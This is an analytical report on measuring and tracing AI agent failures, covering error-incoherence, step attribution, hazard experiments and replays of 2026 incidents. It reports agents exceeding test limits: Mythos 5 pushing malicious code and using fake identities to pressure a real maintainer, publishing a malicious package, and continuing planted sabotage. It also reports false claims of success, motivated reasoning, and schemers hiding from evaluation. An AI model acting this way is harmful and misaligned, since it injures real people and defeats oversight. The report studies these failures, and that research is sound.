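| Same wrong answer every time | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |
| Scattered wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 73% |

The first model consistently gets the same four questions wrong, so asking it again does not help. The second model's errors vary randomly between attempts, so its most common answer over many attempts would nearly always be right.

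Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call the last column *error-incoherence*. It is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. For multiple-choice questions they mainly use a version that replaces squared distance with KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The two versions show similar trends but different levels. A model that picks one of four options at random has an error-incoherence of 50% in the squared version and, with the paper's settings, about 93% in the KL version.

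### Error-incoherence and length

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, and collected at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), they asked each question with ten different sets of example questions and sampled three answers for each set. On SWE-bench, they ran each of 500 software repair tasks 30 times and recorded which unit tests the resulting code passed. They also asked the models about their own attitudes, such as whether they would accept being disconnected.

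Error-incoherence was generally higher on questions where the models' reasoning was longer on average, and on SWE-bench tasks that took more actions. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply. On one question about being disconnected, chosen because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in almost every sample. Open-ended questions about attitudes have no correct answer from which to measure bias, but the spread in meaning between answers also tended to grow with reasoning length.

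Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. They take it as evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They would therefore give more weight to research on badly chosen training goals, which a model could still pursue consistently.

### What the measure does with passes and failures

For a single test that an agent passes with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, bias² is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so on one test it equals the pass rate, *p*. Over many equally weighted tests, it is the chance that a new run would pass the test from a randomly chosen recorded failure.

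Difficulty alone does not guarantee a rise in error-incoherence. If every test in a group is equally hard, a lower pass rate means lower error-incoherence. This helps answer a reader's comment on RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), which called the finding trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes count as variance.

The three agents from the start of the report all fail 33% of 20-step tasks. Error-incoherence is 0% for the agent for which a third of tasks are impossible, and 67% for the other two. The measure therefore detects stable differences between tasks, as pass^2 does, but it cannot distinguish a constant risk from a growing one. When the tasks double in length, error-incoherence falls to 45% for the agent with constant risk and to 20% for the agent with growing risk, because both come closer to failing every time. In this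 simple case, compounding errors lower error-incoherence as tasks get longer, rather than raise it.

The rise must come from how failures are spread over tests. On easy questions, a model may fail only the few it can never answer, which gives a low figure. Harder groups may contain many borderline questions that it sometimes gets right.

Exposure could also contribute on SWE-bench, where the error includes tests that passed before the agent started and fail only if the agent breaks something. Suppose an agent always fails the one test for the fault it should repair and leaves nine other tests intact. Its error-incoherence is 0%. If a longer run with more edits gives it a 10% chance of breaking each of the nine, its error-incoherence rises to 43%, even if each edit is as likely to break something as before.

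### Long reasoning that the model chose

Models reason longer on harder questions, so sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty. Hägele and colleagues controlled for this by splitting each question's samples at their median length. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar average accuracy.

This holds the question fixed, but the model still determines which attempts are long. An attempt may be long because the model got stuck, and being stuck may also make its answer less predictable. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the model. For many questions, a short plausible argument can support only one or two of the options, while longer arguments can support more of them. Answers from long attempts would then vary more, no matter who wrote them.

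Changing the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model reasons, is closer to an experiment than comparing runs that naturally vary in length, because the researchers choose the value. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused error-incoherence, larger budgets should have increased it. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets give models more chance to backtrack and correct errors. They also report that natural variation in length has a much larger effect than the budget, but the size of that association doesn't make it stronger evidence that length is the cause.

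### One early choice or many small ones

Real scatter between runs is not proof that noise built up along the way, because a random choice at the first step can produce it. Suppose an agent randomly picks one of three approaches to a repair at its first step, nothing after that is random, and two tests judge the result. One approach is short, and always passes the first test and fails the second. The other two are long and equally common; one passes both tests and the other fails both. Short and long runs both pass half the tests on average, but error-incoherence is 0% among the short runs and 50% among the long ones.

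*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared 60,000 runs from three models and found that runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that small differences in what a tool returns can make runs diverge even when the model always chooses its most probable output.

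However, an early split does not always decide the result. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 100 tasks. By the second step, runs had diverged on 18.8% of tasks overall and on 50.5% for Llama. But agreement at that step was little better than chance at predicting whether the majority answer would be correct. Many runs that diverge early may be taking different routes to the same answer.

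The same study found that tasks with longer runs produced more distinct sequences of actions, with a rank correlation of 0.51. Some of this is because longer runs have more steps at which they can diverge. If two runs have a 90% chance of matching at each step, independently of earlier steps, their whole sequences match 59% of the time over five steps and 12% over twenty.

Hägele and colleagues argue that variance usually accumulates over a run unless something corrects it. This is plausible for an agent whose small deviations persist, but in the recovery model, where agents leave and rejoin the right course, the share of runs on the wrong course soon levels off. An evaluator cannot tell from final results alone which description is right, but could let several runs share their first few steps and then continue separately. If runs with the same first steps end alike, those steps caused most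 of the variance.

### Imitating an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also built a setting where they could follow errors step by step. They trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. Each model then made 2,048 moves from each of 4,096 starting points, with each move beginning where the model's own previous move had ended.

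Error-incoherence rose over the steps. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but increasing size reduced bias faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right target before they learned to pursue it reliably.

The experiment shows errors carrying forward, though in a narrower sense than in the language-model tests. Each move depended only on the current position, so the model had no text history to imitate, and an error could affect later moves only by changing the position. The model always chose its most probable output, so the variance came from the different starting points.

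RobertM objects that the small models' bias reflects a lack of ability, not a preference for a different target. The models had only one target to learn, so the result is weak evidence of how a model with a competing goal would behave.

Hägele and colleagues motivate the experiment with a theoretical argument. A language model produces a sequence of states, and almost no system that does so acts as an optimiser of a fixed goal, so they expect that property to take considerable effort to train. RobertM replies, quoting an answer by Claude, that almost no such system produces grammatical English either, yet training achieves it. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepts the comparison and says that every useful property takes work. For him, the open question is whether a powerful but imperfect model will pursue a wrong outcome or no consistent outcome.

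### Larger models

Whether larger language models make more consistent errors depends on how hard the questions are. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but larger Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest MMLU questions.

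Some of the rise in error-incoherence on hard questions may reflect progress. If a smaller model always fails a test and a larger one passes it half the time, error-incoherence on that test goes from 0% to 50%.

According to the paper's abstract, larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM considers this selective because most of the experiments showed no change or greater consistency. Sohl-Dickstein answers that two of three settings show a clear positive relation between intelligence and incoherence. One is the imitation of an optimiser, and the other is a 2023 survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Neither measures a language model's errors on a task. The data better support Sohl-Dickstein's more cautious statement that greater intelligence does not consistently make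 errors more coherent.

### Rare tendencies that look like noise

RobertM's main objection is that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure how large or dangerous the error is. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent while being extremely capable. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this would still be a much better position, since any unwanted goal would differ between copies of the model and over time.

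The measure does not support that reply. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time and otherwise always picks option B. Its error-incoherence is 99% in the squared version, even though all its errors are the same. Claude Mythos 5 continued planted sabotage in 13.6% of cases in July 2026. If it was equally likely to do so in every case, its error-incoherence would be 86% by the same calculation, even if every failure served the same purpose.

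Sohl-Dickstein also argues that a deceptive schemer, a model that hides a goal of its own, would show up as bias because it consistently achieves an outcome that people do not want. This holds if the schemer acts on its goal in most runs. If it does so in only 1% of runs, it would show up mostly as variance, and if it behaves well whenever it is being measured, it would not show up at all. Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that good players of many games deliberately vary their moves, so a competent strategy can also look like noise.

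A tendency can also be consistent but depend on something the evaluator has averaged over. If a model always fails a pass-or-fail question after two of the ten sets of example questions and never after the others, its error-incoherence on that question is 80%. Calculating the variance separately within each set would show that the failures are completely predictable from the context.

To look for a rare tendency, an evaluator should compare failures with one another. Two wrong answers from the model that favours option B always agree, while two from the model with scattered errors agree a third of the time. For agents, the evaluator would compare what the failed runs did, such as which safeguard they weakened or who benefited. This requires several failures, which at a 1% failure rate means several hundred runs.

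After the criticism, a co-author conceded that the paper's term "coherence" had caused confusion and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In the same comment, the co-author distinguished this property from strong correlation between errors within a single run, which the paper did not study. Correlation within a run is closer to history dependence, though errors can also cluster because the run was hard from the start.

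*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) proposes experiments to distinguish three kinds of failure within runs. An agent may lose track of information it received early, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose the harmful action. An evaluator would test for the first by repeating the relevant information just before the decision, much as Serval's reminders kept a counter accurate, and for the second by giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. Failures that persist after both changes would be candidates for the third. The essay predicts that lost information explains most of the inconsistency in long runs, but reports no test of this.

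## Tracing a failed run to a step or a condition

People repairing an agent usually start from one failed run and ask which step caused the failure. The cause can mean the first step where something visibly goes wrong, the step a reader of the record blames, or a step whose correction would have changed the outcome. These are three different steps in the following invented run. A shop's agent has to compensate a customer for the late delivery of a €100 order, and the current policy sets compensation at 15%.

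| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the compensation policy | It is last year's version, which says 10% |
| 2 | Looks up the order with a mistyped number | Error message |
| 3 | Looks up the order again | The price was €100 |
| 4 | Works out the amount with a saved spreadsheet | The spreadsheet also uses 10% and gives €10 |
| 5 | Pays the refund | The customer gets €10 instead of €15 |

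The first visible error is at step 2, but the agent fixed it immediately and it didn't affect the payment. An annotator would probably blame step 1. But if the agent restarts from the beginning with the current policy, it may still use the old spreadsheet and pay €10. Replacing step 4 with a calculation at 15% leads to the right payment.

Replacing step 5 with a payment of €15 would also recover the run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a step *decisive* if correcting it would recover the run, and notes that a run may have several decisive steps. Researchers then usually choose the earliest, which here is step 4.

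*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a support agent that issues a refund because of a hidden instruction in a customer's message. The paper argues that blaming the refund call is a mistake, because the agent had already decided on the refund one step earlier. But blocking the call would also have prevented the refund, so an intervention test alone gives no reason to prefer the earlier step.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) defines the decisive step more strictly, as the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions can no longer reach the goal. Of 596 failed customer-service runs by Llama 3.1 8B, only 66 (11.1%) contained such a step. In the rest, the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable. The share varied widely by task and agent. It was 2.3% for Llama 3.1 8B on retail tasks and 36.4%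 on airline tasks, but 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on a set of telecom tasks.

### Finding the step by reading the record

Experts often disagree about which steps to blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts mark every faulty step in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what the agent should have done. In one example, one analyst expects the agent to search the web first, while another accepts an approach that starts with code.

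Narrower instructions seem to help annotators agree. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three annotators on shared examples and asked them to choose the earliest step where the record supported acting. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of 536 failed runs.

Most tests of automated attribution score a model by whether it names the annotated step. Who&When, the collection of failed runs mentioned earlier, has one step labeled as the cause of failure in each of 184 multi-agent runs. The first reported step accuracies were 25.5% on automatically designed systems and 8.8% on hand-built ones. Naagarajan and Streif put the best published results since then at 52% and 28%.

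Part of such a score can come from where the labels fall in the runs. Always naming the last step would be right in 12% of the hand-built runs, better than the original 8.8%. On three sets of customer-service runs, the same rule is right 67% to 96% of the time, because when an agent gives up, the convention is to label the point where it did so. When Naagarajan and Streif counted only failures with a point of no return, the rule did little better than chance. They therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the run's contents.

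Researchers can avoid relying on annotators by creating the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting one error. *AgenTracer* combines replay with error injection to label data for training a small attribution model, and reports that existing reasoning models generally score below 10%. Injection reliably labels the planted error, but a natural failure may depend on several errors, none of which would have caused it alone.

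Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, look for risky steps in trajectories where nobody has attacked the agent. For example, an agent may submit a bank transfer without confirming the recipient and the amount. The benchmark has 596 trajectories, 430 of them unsafe, and they average 24.0 steps. To make 400 of the unsafe ones, the researchers took safe trajectories, had a model propose places for a fault in each, and changed the agent's action or report at one to three of those places. The model then wrote the complete trajectory. Three reviewers checked every candidate, and the researchers discarded any that even one reviewer rejected. The other 30 unsafe trajectories are reconstructions based on audits of office agents.

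The table shows the best model score on each task for the synthetic trajectories. The scores run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

| Task | Best model | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Tell safe trajectories from unsafe ones | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Find the risky steps, given five broad types of fault | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| Find the risky steps and name which of twelve types each is | 36.7 | 73.2 |

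A step counts as found if the model's answer is within three steps of it. An answer in the middle of a 24-step trajectory therefore covers seven steps, or 29% of the total, so even the score of 59.4 may overstate how precisely models locate faults. Models also benefit from seeing what follows the first risky action. When Wang and colleagues cut the unsafe trajectories off just after that action, the best score for telling safe from unsafe trajectories fell to 64.4.

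The labels mark where someone wrote a fault into the text. No agent continued from a corrected version, so the labels don't show whether removing the fault would have prevented the harm.

### Correcting the step and continuing the run

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, judge a diagnosis by its effect instead of comparing it with a label. Their agents handle refunds, recalls and stock corrections for a simulated online shop. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The researchers restore the shop to its state just before that step, carry out the new action and let the original agent continue. They do this five times, then do the same five times with the agent's original action as a control. The score is

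success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action.

The study tested 13 models on 62 failed runs with a median length of 59 steps. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63). None of the differences between models was statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. In five of the runs, no model's correction ever led to success.

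The word "cause" does little to narrow down the explanation for a failed run. In one run, for example, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email was missing or incomplete.

| Proposed change | Successes after the change | Successes after the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up a certain order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
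| Step 42: pay a different refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Changes at steps 34 and 43 appear to repair the run, while the change at step 42 appears to make it worse. The two changes at step 34 gave different results, so the outcome may depend on the replacement as well as the step.

A model can also agree with the others about the step without knowing how to fix the run. GPT-6 Astra chose the other models' most common pick in 87% of runs, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth for repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was 0.43.

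Canale and Soulis also had some models watch runs as they happened. These models had one chance to replace an irreversible action and didn't know how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol's effect on the failing runs fell from 45.2 points with hindsight to 30.6. The model tended to intervene early by making the agent look something up, so the agent could still make the same mistake later.

### Why both versions need several reruns

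A corrected run may succeed because the agent was lucky the second time. As a control, Canale and Soulis repeated the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step. This led to success 27.7% of the time, even though they had selected runs that usually failed when restarted. Without this control, a useless correction would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

Successful runs can also fail when rerun. Luan and colleagues reran 54 of them three times each at temperature zero, and 39 failed at least once. A single failure after someone changes a step is therefore weak evidence that the change did harm.

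Rerunning each version several times gives two success rates to compare, but five reruns of each are a small sample for a single step. In the table, the difference between 3 of 5 and 0 of 5 is compatible with chance (*p* = 0.17 in an exact test), while 5 of 5 against 1 of 5 is borderline (*p* = 0.048). An evaluator needs a little over 20 reruns of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 60%. Five can be enough for an average over 62 runs, because the errors in the individual estimates partly cancel out.

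Counting any success as proof makes the problem worse. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements leads to success. If an agent would recover 20% of the time anyway, five replacements that have no effect would still produce at least one success 67% of the time.

A recovery rate means little without a comparison. *DoVer* (2025) edits a suspected step and continues the run from there. This recovered 18% to 28% of failures on research and web tasks and 49% on a set of mathematics problems. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) compares two kinds of retry on 1,068 failed reasoning problems. Retries with a diagnosis of the error recovered 18.5%, and retries without one recovered 15.1%, so most of the recoveries did not depend on the diagnosis. At most about 16% of these failures contained any correct work before the first error, so there was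 little for a local repair to preserve.

Luan and colleagues found a larger benefit in web tasks. Up to three complete reruns repaired 6.9% of 536 failures. Intervening once at a step with visible symptoms, with an instruction based on those symptoms, repaired 20.1%. Intervening at a random step without that information repaired 3.7%. The comparison does not separate the benefit of choosing the right step from that of the instruction. They also describe a rerun that passed without fixing the original problem. Asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, the agent gave the accepted answer of 30% from general knowledge and never found the weather records.

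The control should be restored from a saved state in the same way as the corrected run, because the saved state may be incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but at the higher tool-failure rate, the copies from 20 of the 24 states differed from the original run. The saved states left out the position in the random-number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference. The test used no language model and the final grade never changed, so it is unknown how much this fault matters in practice.

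### From a decisive step to a disposition

A successful correction shows that the agent could still have completed the task from that step, but not whether the mistake came from a fixed tendency or from something earlier in the run. In the invented example, an evaluator could restore the state before step 4 many times and record how often the agent uses the old spreadsheet. If it does so 90% of the time, the mistake is a stable disposition in that context. The evaluator could then replace the old policy in the agent's history with the current one, leave the files unchanged, and repeat the test. A large drop in the error rate would mean that reading the old policy had made the mistake more likely.

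This is close to the standard that Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose for any claim that an agent's history caused its behaviour. The same agent should continue from the same restored state, with histories that differ only in the proposed cause. They say that AgentDebug, an earlier debugging method, reruns the agent from a critical step with feedback. They also say that it was not reported, for AgentDebug or the other methods they reviewed, how accurately the restored state matched the original.

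### Adding hazards one at a time and together

Evaluators can also trace a failure to a condition of the environment that was there from the start. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) took 618 tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps and added up to four hazards to each:

- One of the user's contacts asks for a change to the task, such as a different password from the one the user chose.
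- Text planted in a record asks for an unrelated action.
- A message asks the agent to make a change in an app that the task does not need.
- A command returns an error that does not reveal whether it took effect.

The instruction and the correct result stay the same in every version of a task. The table gives average percentages over 16 models.

| Hazards present | Runs that pass | Runs with a false claim of success |
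|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 27.4 |
| Contact's request | 37.7 | 59.3 |
| Planted text | 62.8 | 30.9 |
| Request involving another app | 53.6 | 28.8 |
| Ambiguous error | 56.6 | 39.8 |
| All | 31.3 | 61.4 |

With all the hazards present, false claims of success rise by 34 points, but the contact's request alone accounts for a rise of 32. The other hazards may still be harmful. Each run counts only once, however many things go wrong in it, so a hazard can add little when another has already led to a false claim.

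Most of the rise also reflects greater exposure. An agent can falsely claim success only in a run that fails, and the hazards more than doubled the share of runs that failed. If each model had made false claims in the same share of its failed runs as it did without hazards, the overall rate would still have risen to about 57%. The remaining four points come from a change in what models report after failing. This change is large for some models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which falsely claimed success in 51% of its failed runs without hazards and 87% with all of them. The type of failure may explain part of that, because an agent that follows a contact's request may finish the altered task and report it as done.

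### What the combined runs show about interaction

A *factorial design* tests conditions in combination to find out whether the effect of one depends on the others. Lia and Dipta tested six of the sixteen possible combinations of four hazards: no hazards, each hazard alone, and all four together. These six can show that the combined effect differs from a forecast based on the separate effects, but not which pair or group of hazards causes the difference.

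The separate losses add up to 67.3 points, while the combined loss is 38.2. Multiplying the average survival rates, as if the hazards acted independently, gives a predicted pass rate of about 21%, but the observed rate is 31.3%. Lia and Dipta suggest that different hazards often cause the same tasks to fail. Such overlap makes the product too low for the same reason that averaging over unequal tasks made the independent-step baseline too low.

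However, overlap cannot explain all the results. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.6% of tasks with only the contact's request and 56.0% with every hazard present. Claude Opus 5 went from 35.4% to 45.8%. If extra hazards could only break more tasks, adding them could not clearly raise the pass rate. Across all 16 models, the share of runs in which the agent obeyed the contact also fell, from 43.1% to 36.5%. Seeing several odd messages may make a model more careful, or the model may read the contact's message less often when there are others.

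Lia and Dipta also looked for failures that appear only when hazards are combined. They found that 18.9% of the failures flagged in combined runs occurred in none of the matching single-hazard runs, and they call this share an upper bound on interaction. Chance alone can produce such cases. If an agent obeyed the contact in 43% of runs on every task, with or without the other hazards, then 57% of its violations in combined runs would not appear in the matching single-hazard run. The observed share is lower, as expected if the same tasks tend to produce the same failures.

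Thirteen of the models ran each version four times, so an analyst could make a better comparison with the existing data by counting how often a failure in one single-hazard run is missing from another run with the same hazard. If that rate were also about 19%, the combined runs would provide no evidence that interaction caused extra failures.

### What they leave open about order

All the hazards are in place before the agent takes its first step, so the experiment varies what the environment contains but not what has already happened in the run. An agent could obey the contact and then mishandle an ambiguous error, or do these in the opposite order, and the run would get the same two flags. An agent that stops early may also never meet a hazard that arises late in the run. On average, the contact's request reached the agent in 77.4% of the combined runs that contained it, and the planted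 text reached the agent in 56.0% of those that contained it.

To test whether one failure leads to another, an evaluator could vary the order in which the agent meets the hazards. In half of the runs, the contact's request would come before the ambiguous error, and in the other half after it, with everything else the same. If agents mishandled the error more often when the request came first, the evaluator could restore those runs to the moment before the error and vary the history and the environment separately, as Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues did with database writes.

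## Replaying real incidents

In July 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing took unsanctioned actions against real people. Investigators later restarted the worst of those runs many times with edited histories. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to find a piece of protected data in one of two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters.

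In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the limits of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

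If each of the 19 actions had fallen in a randomly chosen run, the expected number of runs with at least one would be

122 × (1 − (121/122)^19) = 17.7.

The actual number was 10, so the actions were clustered, like the accidents among Greenwood and Yule's factory workers. One possible reason is that the models differed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine affected Mythos 5 runs, so the calculation can be repeated for each model.

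| Model | Runs | Actions | Affected runs expected at random | Affected runs observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 14.2 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 was clearly the most prone to such actions, but differences between models explain little of the clustering. Accounting for these differences lowers the expected number of affected runs only from 17.7 to 16.2. If Mythos 5's 17 actions had been spread at random across its 43 runs, the chance that they all occurred in nine or fewer runs would be about 1 in 2,800.

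The remaining clustering doesn't show that one action made the next more likely, because runs of the same model also differed from the start. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards transgressive methods, although some agents used such methods even when they had everything they needed. If agents were more likely to take risky actions throughout the faulty runs, those actions would cluster there even if none led to another.

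Some of the actions clearly depended on earlier ones. For example, an agent has no use for fake reviewers until it has submitted code for review. UK AISI attributes most of the 19 cases to one sustained line of activity, so the count also depends on how investigators divide that activity into actions.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Giving each agent a fresh context would not remove this dependence on earlier runs, because the messages remain in the environment. To separate the explanations, an analyst would need to know each run's network and instructions, when each action occurred, and what earlier agents had left behind.

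### Restarting the run from an edited summary

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the point in the most serious run where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They used the usual compaction process to summarise the run so far, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added 0 to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

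The task and the stage of the attack stayed the same. For each even number of clarifications, 25 copies of the model continued from the summary for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the tools' replies, so no action reached the internet.

Adding facts about the victim had no detectable effect in this test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run with all 16 clarifications, just as it did with fewer. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

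The test could easily have missed a smaller effect of those facts, because it counted a run as continuing if the agent attacked, tried to attack or prepared to attack at any point in 50 turns. Suppose the clarifications had cut the chance of such a step from 50% to 10% a turn. If turns were independent, more than 99% of runs would still contain at least one such step. Over five turns, the same cut would lower that share from 97% to 41%. Recording the turn at which each copy first resumed the attack would show whether the clarifications delayed it.

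The other models continued from Mythos 5's history rather than their own, much as models did in the tests of planted sabotage. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 frequently carried on with the attack, while Opus 5.5 never did. Models that stopped usually did not undo the earlier actions against the maintainer.

### Calling an attack harmful and continuing it

Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned separate copies of the model that had the same summaries. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its rate of attack did not change as the clarifications accumulated, so an evaluator who relied on those answers would have wrongly expected the model to stop.

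A question is a poor substitute for a step in the run partly because it changes the context by directing the model's attention to harm, which the model may not consider otherwise. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The results also depend on the question's wording. When asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether an attack would hurt a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour.

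The model's answer can also change after the evaluator records it. In the runs with 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn, and it increasingly replied that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Some of the gap may therefore come from comparing an answer given at the start of a continuation with actions taken later in it.

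Järviniemi and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*, meaning that the model's conclusions depend partly on whether they would let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument from the models' answers, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. In one of the most common, the model treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models, so a general lack of ability does not explain them.

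### Evidence of realism in Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other incidents, in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic finds that the models were biased in reading the evidence that the internet was real, and reckless in pursuing the task. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling their surroundings simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

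The most serious of the four also involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed the tool outputs from that run one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as simulated 72% of the time and otherwise did not address whether they were real.

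The comparison overstates the effect of the model's own earlier steps. The fresh copies answered a direct question, but the agent had to raise the question itself. The fresh copies also had no instructions saying there was no internet access. A closer control would give fresh copies those instructions and the question, but none of the intervening steps.

Anthropic then added evidence that the systems were real and restarted the run from two early points. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, the added evidence raised the share of continuations that acknowledged the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share that acted outside the permitted environment stayed near 45%. That rate could have risen or fallen a lot, so this is better evidence than AISI's replays that facts about realism had little effect on behavior.

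A single line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet had a much stronger effect. The model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. Differences between the tests may explain why this appears to conflict with AISI's finding that Mythos 5 attacked despite 16 clarifications. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary that also described the attack under way. AISI also followed the model for ten times as many turns. Testing the same sentence in both positions for the same number of turns would show how much its position matters.

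Anthropic varied the position of another message, a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read. When one, two or three of its own turns followed the reminder, it stopped 55%, 45% and 40% of the time, respectively. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a *momentum effect*, in which the model continues a course of action partly because it has already been following it.

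The fall from 90% to 40% may not accurately predict how soon a reminder wears off in practice. If the turns after the reminder were copied unchanged from the original run, the edited history showed an agent ignoring the reminder. Few real runs would produce such a history, because Mythos 5 would usually have stopped immediately after the reminder. The model may have been imitating the agent that apparently ignored the reminder, or the reminder may have had less effect because it was further back in the history. Replacing the offending turns with harmless ones would help distinguish these explanations.

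The causes also differed between models. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but assumed it had permission. More evidence that the company was real lowered the rate at which it engaged with the company's system only from 69% to 67%. A notice on the system denying permission lowered the rate to 23%, with most of the remaining engagement limited to reading data, and a direct prohibition lowered it to zero.

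### When an agent stops by luck

In another of the incidents, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and ended its attack. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations, so the original run alone would have given a much too favourable impression of the model's judgement.

Anthropic notes that the long-run risk depends on whether successive decisions to stop are independent. If each block of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of a stop, 43% of runs would stop within 100 actions and 94% within 500. If instead some continuations were certain to stop and the rest never would, the figure would stay at 5.5% regardless of run length. Longer continuations could distinguish the first case, a fixed per-step disposition, from the second, heterogeneity between runs. The evaluator would need to keep supplying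 similar evidence, because the model never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one.

### Choosing a run because it went wrong

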